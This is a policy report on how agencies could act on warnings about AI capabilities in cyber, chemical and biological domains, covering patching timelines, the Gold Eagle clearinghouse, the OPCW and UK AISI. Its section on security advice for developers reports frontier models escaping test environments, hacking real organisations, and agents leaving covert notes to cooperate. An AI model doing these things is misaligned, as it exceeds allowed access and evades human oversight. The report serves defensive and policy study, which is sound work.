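Each grade should mark a fixed level of ability, not the size of the change since the last model. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that a system which reacts only to sudden jumps could miss a danger that builds in small steps. With fixed levels, a model only slightly better than its predecessor still triggers a warning when it crosses a threshold.

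## Acting on a cyber warning

When an agency learns that an upcoming model can break into networks, defenders have until its release to make those networks harder to attack. With early access, they can use the model to find many of the flaws that attackers would later find with it. The work involves scanning for flaws, checking and ranking the findings, writing patches, and getting the patches installed. AI has sped up scanning far more than installation.

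### Five steps from a warning to a patch

In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a run of about ten days found 2,300 candidate flaws and cost about $1.2 million. Few defenders could pay for a search on that scale. Most would also need an accurate list of their own software first, since a hospital, for example, cannot scan programs it doesn't know it has.

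Checking removes the false findings. OpenAI's system reproduced 1,700 of the 2,300 flaws and built 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a computer. Security teams without such a system have to check by hand. A survey in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) found that nearly half of the teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings they have not fully verified, citing lack of time. Checking may soon get easier. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated" because companies have learned to sort real flaws from false ones with the newest models.

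Ranking flaws depends most on a sector agency's knowledge. A scan that finds an exploitable flaw can't show which products criminals are attacking this month. On 30 October, CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product, that attackers were already exploiting. CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix one and two weeks to fix the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). An agency with too few engineers to fix both at once could tell from the deadlines which to fix first.

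Someone then has to write the patches. During OpenAI's ten-day run, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind. At that pace, fixing the flaws behind 948 working attacks would take about three months if each attack needs its own patch. OpenAI says it will submit patches with its reports, which should help, but the kernel's maintainers still have to review them in case a fix creates a new flaw.

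Even a simple patch can be slow to reach users. An Anthropic researcher reported another kernel flaw, which an attacker could exploit over the internet without logging in. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed. The kernel's maintainers released a fix that changed four lines of code in mid-October, but at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many organisations, were still preparing their versions.

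### Measured patching times and a 30-day window

The June order allows the government 30 days with a covered model. That period is a useful benchmark for others, though the order does not guarantee it to them.

| Case | Time | Compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's deadline for the more urgent Ivanti flaw | 3 days | A tenth |
| CISA's deadline for the other Ivanti flaw | 14 days | About half |
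| Linux fix reaching Ubuntu and Red Hat | More than two weeks | More than half |
| Critical patches at 45% of surveyed EU providers of IT services | More than three months | More than three times as long |

The first two rows are orders, so they show what CISA thinks necessary, not what agencies achieved. The figure in the last row, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, may understate the problem for small organisations, many of which depend on such providers to install their patches. Attackers are often faster than all of them. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a working method.

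A scan as long as OpenAI's, followed by a two-week wait for Ubuntu and Red Hat, would use 24 of the 30 days. That would leave six days to check and rank the findings, write the patch and install it on every machine. Most organisations therefore can't expect to finish in a month and should begin with the systems outsiders can reach.

Temporary measures can protect systems that have not been patched. For the Linux flaw, administrators could turn off the affected feature and restart the programs using it, or block a type of network traffic that legitimate users rarely send. Some industrial equipment is hard to patch, so its operators need a plan for running it disconnected from the office network. In a survey that Help Net Security describes, every industrial security chief who answered said their plants would keep running if attackers took over the office computers, but their engineers were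 less sure. A plant that receives a warning could use the time to test this by disconnecting the equipment for a day.

Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can now turn that information into a working attack within hours. An organisation that takes three months to install the patch may be less safe during that time than when nobody knew about the flaw. Suppliers should therefore prepare their patches in private, release them all on the same day and publish the temporary measures with them.

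### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 was meant to coordinate much of this work. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators may take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scanning, find and validate flaws, decide which to repair first, and coordinate patch distribution.

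The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking flaws. According to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), officials declined to name the members, describing them only as open-source software partners and American infrastructure companies. SC Media expected Anthropic to join and noted that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

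In August, CISA described software that takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and merges duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Each qualifying report opens a case on the platform CISA uses to connect researchers with software suppliers. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University hosted that platform until 17 September, when CISA launched a replacement on its own systems. Suppliers now learn of flaws through a platform CISA hosts, although Treasury leads the clearinghouse.

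Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted nearly every part. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, said the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the money for enough analysts. A report that waited a month for an analyst would use up the whole 30-day window. Moving the platform to CISA may not help, since the administration has hollowed out that agency too, according to Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor. Moussouris also thought Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships for the job. One argument for Treasury is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

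Stamos saw no need for the clearinghouse, since private groups such as the Linux Foundation have set up their own. He has a point about scanning, because Gold Eagle can only coordinate its members, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they choose. It would probably be more useful for ranking flaws and telling operators what to do about them, because the government knows which products foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting and a private group may not.

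Companies also had legal reasons to hesitate. As of 29 July, the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that a bank that reported its flaws could face regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law on sharing cyber information protects some of these reports, but it was due to expire on 30 September, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. Before joining, a company should check whether Congress has renewed the law.

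As of December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many patches have followed, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it has shortened any of the five steps.

Gold Eagle also differs from the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed because it collects software flaws rather than evidence of what models can do. Section 2(d) does not mention the Commerce Department, which houses the AI institute. But Gold Eagle's records could still contain capability signals. If the number of confirmed flaws found with one model suddenly tripled, the institute would want to know that week. An official told CyberScoop that the scale of discovery had already made a "step function change" (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Sending the institute the monthly counts for each model would take almost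 no effort.

### Early access and the Mythos release

A clearinghouse passes on flaws that others have found, while early access lets trusted partners search for flaws themselves using the unreleased model. A bank, for example, can then examine private software that no outside researcher could scan.

The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Gold explains that some AI companies have held back their most advanced models so that key partners could patch their systems first. The restriction gave the first users a head start over attackers who could only have used the model through an ordinary account.

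Anthropic could not alone determine how long the head start would last, because that also depended on competitors such as OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had also exceeded UK AISI's trends by May. Partners could also lose access to the model. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline, then relaxed the order weeks later. A partner running a scan at the time presumably had to stop or switch to another model. Future agreements should specify whether partners may finish their defensive work if the government restricts a model.

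The June order made early access official policy, though voluntary. Developers and the government are to choose the trusted partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. It also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A rural hospital with a powerful scanner but no engineer would get a long list of flaws that no one there could fix, so it needs help with patching at least as much as access.

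### Favouring large firms and risking leaks

Critics object that early access helps the organisations that need it least. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the order could create a tiered system in which certain companies get the most capable models first. Early notice of software flaws has caused a similar problem. In an account of more recent leaks, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 30 October recalls that a handful of companies had early notice in 2014 of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Those companies then advertised that they were already safe, while suppliers of Linux were caught unprepared.

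Every additional partner also makes a leak more likely. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking something important before release, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 partners, 39% with 50, and 63% with 100. A central store of unpatched flaws carries a similar risk, and Moussouris called Gold Eagle's store "a juicy target for adversaries". In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaking them.

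Giving some organisations early access is usually better than giving it to none. If nobody gets it, large and small organisations must all start patching on the day attackers get the model. A leak also doesn't always destroy the benefit. Companies had kept two serious processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, secret for almost six months when the news came out in early 2018, six days ahead of plan, so they lost only about 3% of the planned time. But a leak in the first week would have done far more harm, especially to organisations that had no notice.

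Early access to the model should go first to those whose patches protect the most other people, even if they are volunteers with no money. A bank that patches its own website protects its own customers, while a team that maintains a common piece of open-source software can protect every organisation using it. Volunteer teams may need free use of the model and paid help with reviewing its findings. Large firms that only protect themselves have a weaker claim, although a payment system or a power grid may be important enough to justify early access.

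Organisers can also limit what a leak reveals by giving each partner only what it needs. Most partners need the model or details of the flaws in their own products, but not a list of everyone else's flaws. To prepare, a small utility needs only the date of a patch and a temporary measure to use until then, and its supplier can send both without explaining the flaw.

### The proposed information-sharing center

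Defenders need to keep sharing what they learn after the model is released and early access ends, because attacks continue. The 2025 US AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. Several industries already have such centers, through which competing companies warn each other about attacks.

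*AI Integrity* argues that the center should include AI developers as well as infrastructure operators. States may try to steal or tamper with a model, and a developer that detects such an attack could warn the others. In one of the paper's scenarios, foreign agents corrupt a popular coding model so that it adds hidden flaws to American software, and the developer doesn't notice for nine months. Once it did, banks and power companies using that software would need its warning immediately.

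| | Gold Eagle | Center in the AI Action Plan | Center in *AI Integrity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Treasury | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| Main participants | AI companies, open-source maintainers, infrastructure operators | Infrastructure operators | Developers, data center operators, security agencies |
| Main information | Flaws in software | Threats to AI security | Attacks on developers and their models |
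| Status | Operating since July 2026 | Proposed | Proposed |

A drawback of the wider membership is that developers may not want to describe an attack on their training data in front of rivals. AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have already agreed to share some information, though *AI Integrity* points out that the government takes no part in the agreement. The paper also recommends explicit legal protection for reports of attacks on models, because existing exemptions from competition law may not cover them. A center could start with a separate channel for developers and send operators only the warnings that affect them.

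More than 20 leaders and experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Despite this support, the center doesn't exist yet. *AI Integrity* still treated it as a proposal in 2026, and the White House's July statement on Gold Eagle doesn't mention it. An agency should consider it a plan until Homeland Security announces otherwise.

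### Security advice for model developers

Sector agencies also know things that developers need to know before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The agencies have decades of experience with keeping programs inside sealed networks. On 16 October, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported on guidance that CISA and the NSA had written with the American AI institute.

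Much of the guidance applies ordinary network security to AI. Developers should secure each layer around the model, including its tools, the computer it runs on and the wider network, so that if one layer fails, another can still block or detect an escape. They should also use outside monitoring tools to check that the model hasn't gained access it shouldn't have. Experts told CyberScoop that the summer's test environments lacked such controls and monitoring.

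Other recommendations address problems specific to AI agents. Testers should look for places where agents could leave notes for each other and cooperate in secret. They should not rely only on other AI systems to monitor the model being tested. The president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Cybersecurity and AI experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured combining human oversight with technical controls and AI monitors, but developers would still need to find enough people to do the oversight.

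The agencies also advise developers to write rules for when to shut down a test, to let independent auditors examine their controls, and to have senior executives decide whether a paused project should restart. This advice is voluntary and came only after the escapes. CISA and the NSA could probably have given the advice about networks a year earlier if someone had asked them to review a test environment. The advice about agents leaving notes would have been harder to write before anyone had seen them do it. An exchange could get both kinds of advice sooner by having agency specialists inspect a developer's test environment before each major test and by sending them a report within days of anything going wrong.

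## Chemical and biological threats

A poison can't be patched like a software flaw, and a vaccine against a new disease may take years. An agency that learns an AI model has become better at chemistry or biology can try to keep materials away from attackers, look for people seeking them, or prepare hospitals for an attack. For chemical weapons, it can get help from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspectors and laboratories, but there is no equivalent body for biological weapons.

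### What the OPCW could trade with an AI institute

The OPCW has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 of them in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these inspections, 130 were at general chemical plants rather than sites declared for chemicals on the treaty's control lists. Inspectors with this experience could tell an AI safety institute which questions working chemists might ask for legitimate reasons. Without this advice, the institute might recommend filters that wrongly treat many chemists as suspects.

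The OPCW also has direct evidence about a real weapons programme. Its staff have interviewed experts who worked on chemical weapons for the Assad government in Syria, and in January 2026 the new Syrian authorities gave them 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Threat modellers would want to know where that programme struggled, although a state's experience is a poor guide to that of a small group with far fewer resources. The files are far too sensitive to hand over, but an institute could ask the OPCW whether a step that the institute's testers find difficult also delayed the programme's chemists, and get a yes-or-no answer.

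In return, the institute could tell the OPCW which parts of a chemist's work the newest models can do, often before those models are available to the public. It could also test commercial chemistry software on the OPCW's behalf and red-team the AI tools that the OPCW is considering for its own use.

Before sending a restricted result, the institute should ask who will see it. In January 2026, OPCW staff arrived at a Syrian base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned they were gone. The OPCW wrote to the Syrian government about the cylinders and, a week later, sent the letter to every member state, as a 2013 decision on Syria's weapons required. That decision covers only Syria, but a body with 193 members may often find it hard to keep information from some of them. Outsiders want the OPCW's files too. In the five months or so to March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially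 malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign.

The OPCW would also have little power to act on a warning. Speaking about allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, the Director-General said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" and that the matter rested with the member states. The same limit would probably apply to a report that someone in a member country was using a model to develop a weapon. Urgent warnings should therefore go to the national agency concerned, while the OPCW is better suited to slower work such as updating inspections.

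### The expert group on AI

In July 2024, the OPCW's Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. Its 15 members came from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries, and they worked throughout 2025. Their mandate covered six technical areas, from planning chemical syntheses to training inspectors. They also had to identify signs that might reveal misuse and existing safeguards that could help prevent it. They published their final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026.

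The group found that AI lowers one of the barriers to making chemical weapons. Illicit makers have historically needed hands-on experience, special equipment, and ingredients that are hard to buy. AI tools now make planning easier because they can propose ways to make a chemical and shorten the search for a suitable one, but someone still has to get the materials and do the work.

Remotely operated laboratories could lower the other barriers. A customer of a "cloud lab" sends instructions over the internet and machines at the lab carry them out, so the customer may never handle the ingredients. An agency that watches purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. Staff at the software company or the lab would have the best chance of noticing a suspicious customer, for example through an unusual pattern of questions. OPCW inspectors would learn of the customer only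 if those staff told them.

The group also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be very toxic. Someone would still have to make such a molecule and test whether it was as toxic as predicted. The experiment therefore supports testing chemistry software before release more than it supports expecting an attack. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed such tests for biological AI models, and the group thinks similar ones might suit chemistry tools.

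None of the 16 recommendations mentions AI institutes, and UK AISI appears in the report only as background. Several recommendations call for contact with companies, and an institute could contribute to at least five.

| Recommendation | Contacts the group suggests | What an AI institute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor automated laboratories (no. 2) | Academic and industrial developers | Tests of AI agents that run laboratory equipment |
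| Strengthen outside relationships (no. 3) | UN bodies, member states, non-governmental organisations, AI safety frameworks | Regular briefings on new models |
| List the vendors of AI synthesis software (no. 4) | The vendors | Tests of which products refuse dangerous requests |
| Build partnerships (no. 5) | AI and chemistry communities, publishers | Introductions to the developers of the most advanced models |
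| List signs of misuse (no. 6) | Experts from member states | Examples from red-teaming |

The companies in recommendations 2 and 4 mostly sell laboratory automation and chemistry software. General-purpose models can also answer chemistry questions, but only recommendation 5 covers their developers, and it aims mainly to teach them about the treaty. The group doesn't propose that these developers send test results to the OPCW. Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own software, training and staff.

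One reason for this emphasis is that, as the group notes, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in a slide presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and member states. Recommendation 3 is broad enough to cover an AI institute, so the OPCW could start talking to one without amending anything.

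The group proposes that the OPCW explore AI tools that look for chemical threats its control lists miss. Inspectors could use the results to prepare, but a list of gaps in the treaty's controls would be as dangerous as a threat model if an attacker obtained it. Before anyone runs the tools, the OPCW should decide who may read the results.

### After the report

On 10 March 2026, the Director-General told the OPCW's Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees its work, that the board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. The board's next session was due in early May, according to an OPCW meeting summary (2025), but it is unclear whether the board adopted the report there. Sabrina Dallafior took over as Director-General in July, so the endorsement may have been left to her. The Director-General responds to the board in a note to the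 Council, as happened after the previous session (OPCW, 2025). Such a note would be the place to find which recommendations the OPCW has accepted.

Member states had already begun to respond. The OPCW (2026) lists at least eight statements on emerging technologies from the March session. Germany welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser, and looked forward to "concrete steps" (Korczynski, 2026). The European Union offered further voluntary funding and asked for contributions from outside experts (Attas, 2026). India was more cautious and wanted member states to discuss the recommendations first, including their cost and their effect on the organisation's priorities (India, 2026).

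The AI adviser may be the most useful of these developments for an exchange, because an institute would finally have an obvious person to call. India's request is likely to slow anything that needs new money, so the two sides could begin with a briefing from an institute, which would cost very little.

Britain raised the subject again in November, telling the annual conference that AI offers opportunities for verification but could also change "the nature and prevalence of the threat", according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records that Britain had asked members at an earlier Council session to update verification for new technology, including through the treaty's 2028 review conference. AI models will have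 changed a great deal by 2028, so an institute and the OPCW would be unwise to wait until then to start talking.

### Toxins fall under both treaties

In February 2026, five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died after being poisoned with a lethal toxin. The toxin comes from a frog, but chemists can also make it. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He added that the Biological Weapons Convention could also apply.

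An institute that finds a model unusually capable with toxins should tell both its chemical and its biological contacts. If it has to choose between them, each group may assume that the other is handling the result. Britain has backed an OPCW plan for a network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins, which would be useful even if no AI model ever helped someone carry out a poisoning.

### Biology without inspectors

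The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but gives no organization the job of checking compliance. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Members exchange yearly reports about their laboratories. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action. The convention's support unit has no inspection records to share with an AI institute and no staff who could investigate a warning.

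The work therefore falls to national agencies, and most countries divide it among several. Suppose an institute finds that a new model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure that beginners usually fail. The health department wants to know whether hospitals could cope with an outbreak, the defence department asks which foreign programmes might benefit, and the research agency asks whether it should tighten rules for the laboratories it funds. These questions are sensible, but none of the three bodies has to decide whether to ask the developer to delay the model.

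O'Brien and colleagues would put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of biological warnings in the United States. The department would at least have to deal with any outbreak, but it knows less about attackers than the intelligence agencies do, so it would need their help to judge whether the failed procedure had ever stopped anyone.

### A proposed fusion center

Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 essay in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, she argues that biology is much less prepared than cyber security (Hersman, 2026). She writes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that government and industry already have ways to share information about them. Biological cases, she writes, are rare,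 their details are often highly classified, and there are no similar ways to share information about them. She expects a period in which models approach dangerous thresholds while officials and companies have few shared facts.

Her remedy is an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent office where companies and government could exchange classified information. It would prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biology. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and what their models can do, but not identifiable user records. The government would contribute intelligence about real attackers. The center would also run classified tests, and companies would help govern it.

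Hersman acknowledges that few people could take part, because security clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. She suggests having a core group of cleared experts, giving others one-time briefings, and producing versions of documents at a lower classification so that more people can read them. A company's biosecurity team might learn what kind of request to watch for without learning who had made one.

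Hersman's claim that biology has no mechanisms is a little too strong. TRAINS covers biology, and UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 testing OpenAI's biological safeguards. But her claim seems right in a narrower sense, because these arrangements were built for testing models and don't give a company a routine way to learn what intelligence agencies know about real attackers or to report a worrying user.

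The hardest part of her design is the bar on using shared data for regulatory or law enforcement action, which is meant to encourage companies to report honestly. The bar makes sense for test results, since a company that fears punishment may stop looking for problems, but much less sense for a user who appears to be building a weapon, because someone has to stop him. A company could send the general pattern to the center and the person's identity to the police, under separate rules. The staff who receive both must know about the separation beforehand, or they will spend the first day of an emergency getting legal advice.

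Hersman cites three research groups that also want closer exchange. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a single federal point for information about AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for sharing intelligence with developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommended sharing more information with the industry. The Super Intelligence Force is a poor substitute for a classified channel, but its report is due to cover biosecurity and could recommend creating one.

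### Companies that supply biologists

None of these plans would work well without the companies that supply biologists. Firms that make DNA to order are the most important, because they can refuse an order before anything harmful exists. Many already screen customers and orders.

A DNA synthesis firm needs much less information than a test designer. An agency could ask the firm to have a specialist review one category of order for three months, without naming the model that prompted the request or describing what it could do. The firm could then report how many orders it stopped and whether that number had changed. If an institute saw the number rise soon after a model's release, it would have a reason to test that model again, although the rise might only reflect closer review.

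A firm's checks protect nobody if the customer can buy from a less careful firm, possibly in another country. Extra checks also delay honest researchers, including some who are working on vaccines. A request to the firms should therefore have an end date, and the agency should have to justify any extension.

Cloud labs could play a similar part. The OPCW's group cites a count by the research organisation RAND that found only 15 organisations running them, few enough for an agency to contact each one directly. The group suggests encouraging them to check their customers and set up ways to spot suspicious experiments. It would be far easier to agree on this now than after many more organisations start running cloud labs.

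### Why a biological signal is hard to read

Even with good channels, an agency may not know how to interpret a biological result. Hersman cites a large test in which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices shows that the two can differ widely. Some participants had AI models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

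If the two groups were almost equal in size, those percentages mean that four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths or almost tripling it. Reliably detecting even a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

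A later statistical model used the results of individual tasks, which provide more data than the few people who finished the whole sequence. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around this estimate includes no effect. If the gain is real, it could compound over several steps, making success on three independent tasks about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). However, real tasks are rarely independent, and the number of people who finished the sequence did not show such a gain.

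An official could fairly report that the trial found no clear benefit from AI, but it would be wrong to say that AI does not help beginners or that it nearly triples the danger. The models tested are more than a year old, and no similar trial with 2026 models appears to exist. An agency that needs an answer about a current model has to choose between laboratory evidence on older models and newer evidence from computer-based tests.

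Developers have had to make decisions without better evidence. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift claim is compatible with the trial, because the trial studied beginners and Anthropic was writing about people with money and expertise. A model might give a professional team useful advice that a beginner could not carry out.

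A developer's decision that a model has not crossed a threshold can therefore mislead an agency, because each threshold refers to a particular kind of attacker and a particular level of help. Hersman quotes one threshold that concerns state programmes with moderate resources and another that concerns highly dangerous new threats. A model could stay below both and still make an existing danger worse. Officials should ask the developer which attackers it considered and how close the decision was.

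In September 2026, Anthropic reported research attempts that it had stopped. This evidence comes from real users, unlike the evidence from a trial or a threshold decision. It is incomplete because a company can count only the attempts it notices. If the number doubled the following year, the cause might be more attempts or better monitoring. Most requests about dangerous biology probably come from students and scientists, and a conversation seldom reveals whether someone has a laboratory.

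An agency could learn more by comparing these reports with its own files. The developer would describe, without names, how far each user seemed to have got and what they asked for next. The agency might recognise a difficulty from an earlier case, or point out that a detail the developer's staff had thought unimportant was the dangerous part of the request. The developer could then search its records for other users who had asked about that detail.

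### What an agency can do with a warning

The available responses differ so much that the same warning procedure won't suit every threat.

| | Cyber | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response | Temporary measures, then a patch | Ask suppliers to check certain buyers | Ask DNA firms and laboratories to check certain orders |
| Slow response | Replace equipment that nobody can patch | Train and equip emergency crews | Develop vaccines and treatments |
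| International inspectors | None | OPCW | None |
| Real cases to learn from | Many every day | Few | Very few |

Some responses to biological threats take so long that a capability signal is unlikely to arrive in time. A treatment, for example, might take three years to develop. If the length of tasks models can finish in biology doubled every eight months, the slower of UK AISI's two estimates for cyber security, then three years before reaching a dangerous level, models could finish tasks only about 4% as long as at that level (2<sup>−36/8</sup>). A test at that point would show almost nothing of interest. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the figure would be about 0.5%. These calculations are only illustrative, because nobody has established such a trend in biology.

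Governments therefore have to justify preparations that take a long time without waiting for a model to fail a test. Faster outbreak detection and better-equipped hospitals are worth having for natural disease alone, and training for chemical accidents is worthwhile regardless of AI. The OPCW's Director-General said the most effective prevention was national laws and the ability to protect citizens from chemical incidents.

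A capability signal is more useful for fast responses that an agency can reverse than for projects like building a new vaccine factory, which are much harder to undo. After one worrying result, the agency could ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards, ask DNA firms for three months of extra checks, and have its own analysts review the threat model. If a second test by a different team found nothing, the agency could cancel the extra checks, and the false alarm would have used some staff time and delayed some orders.

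The developer can act fastest, since it can change its safeguards or delay the model within days. The agency should use the time this gains to warn suppliers and tell them when it expects an open-weight model with the same ability to be released.

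## The British arrangement and sharing between countries

When the British government renamed its AI institute, it named the agencies for officials to call if a new model is unusually good at chemistry or hacking. But the institute, UK AISI, may not get a model in time to find such capabilities. Most leading models come from American companies, so it depends on those companies, and lately on the White House, to let it test them before release.

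### UK AISI's partners in government

In February 2025, the UK government announced that the institute would assess the risks of advanced models with Dstl, the defence laboratory, and build on the NCSC's expertise in cyber security. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

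Of these three links, only the one with the Home Office came with a joint team. The wording about Dstl and the NCSC could cover anything from a shared laboratory to an occasional phone call. The government also did not explain in the announcement how staff would move between the bodies, who at the institute may read Dstl's threat models, or which results Dstl would get in return. Some of these terms are presumably secret. An official joining the arrangement should ask to see them, starting with the terms for secondments. A Dstl chemist who spent three months at the institute could compare an AI model's answers with Dstl's threat model without Dstl having to send the threat model to anyone.

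The partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been more visible. In December 2026 the NCSC issued its own warning alongside UK AISI's results on Zero Energy, so network operators got advice and test results together. In the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight after models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations. He said detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. Whitehouse named no company or institute, and outsiders can't tell whether the NCSC gave UK AISI more specific criticism in private.

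Britain is adding another body for biology, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely computing, model credits and access to their models. The lab will start with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Its scientists will work with the newest models, so they may notice a new ability before anyone tests for it. UK AISI should arrange for the lab to report such discoveries, and should take into account that the lab relies on the companies whose models it would be reporting on.

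### Who decides, and what the public learns

In the United States, the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The 2025 British announcement gave no one a comparable power. UK AISI also has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A British finding therefore serves as advice to the developer, to ministers and, through the NCSC, to the organisations that might be attacked. This avoids a secret threshold that outsiders cannot question. But it is not clear from the announcement who would decide if Dstl and UK AISI disagreed about a chemistry result a week before a release.

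In July 2026, the government announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Officials at the American institute also reportedly began answering to the White House that year, but informally, whereas Britain set out its change in a public fact sheet. The British move should make a warning from the institute harder for ministers to overlook. However, the Cabinet Office also took over the job of getting the civil service to adopt AI, and officials promoting a model may not welcome bad news about it.

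Britain makes more of its results public. In December 2025, UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report found that the time red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The government plans to publish such reports regularly. UK AISI also reports on individual models, which the American institute largely stopped doing in 2026, so a US hospital may now learn more about an American model from UK AISI than from the American institute.

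### Agreements between institutes

In April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together, share information about models and explore staff exchanges. The next month, UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work closely with its American counterpart. In December, the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. Such joint exercises are much harder than signing a statement of shared aims. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) classes them as collaboration, meaning joint work towards a shared goal.

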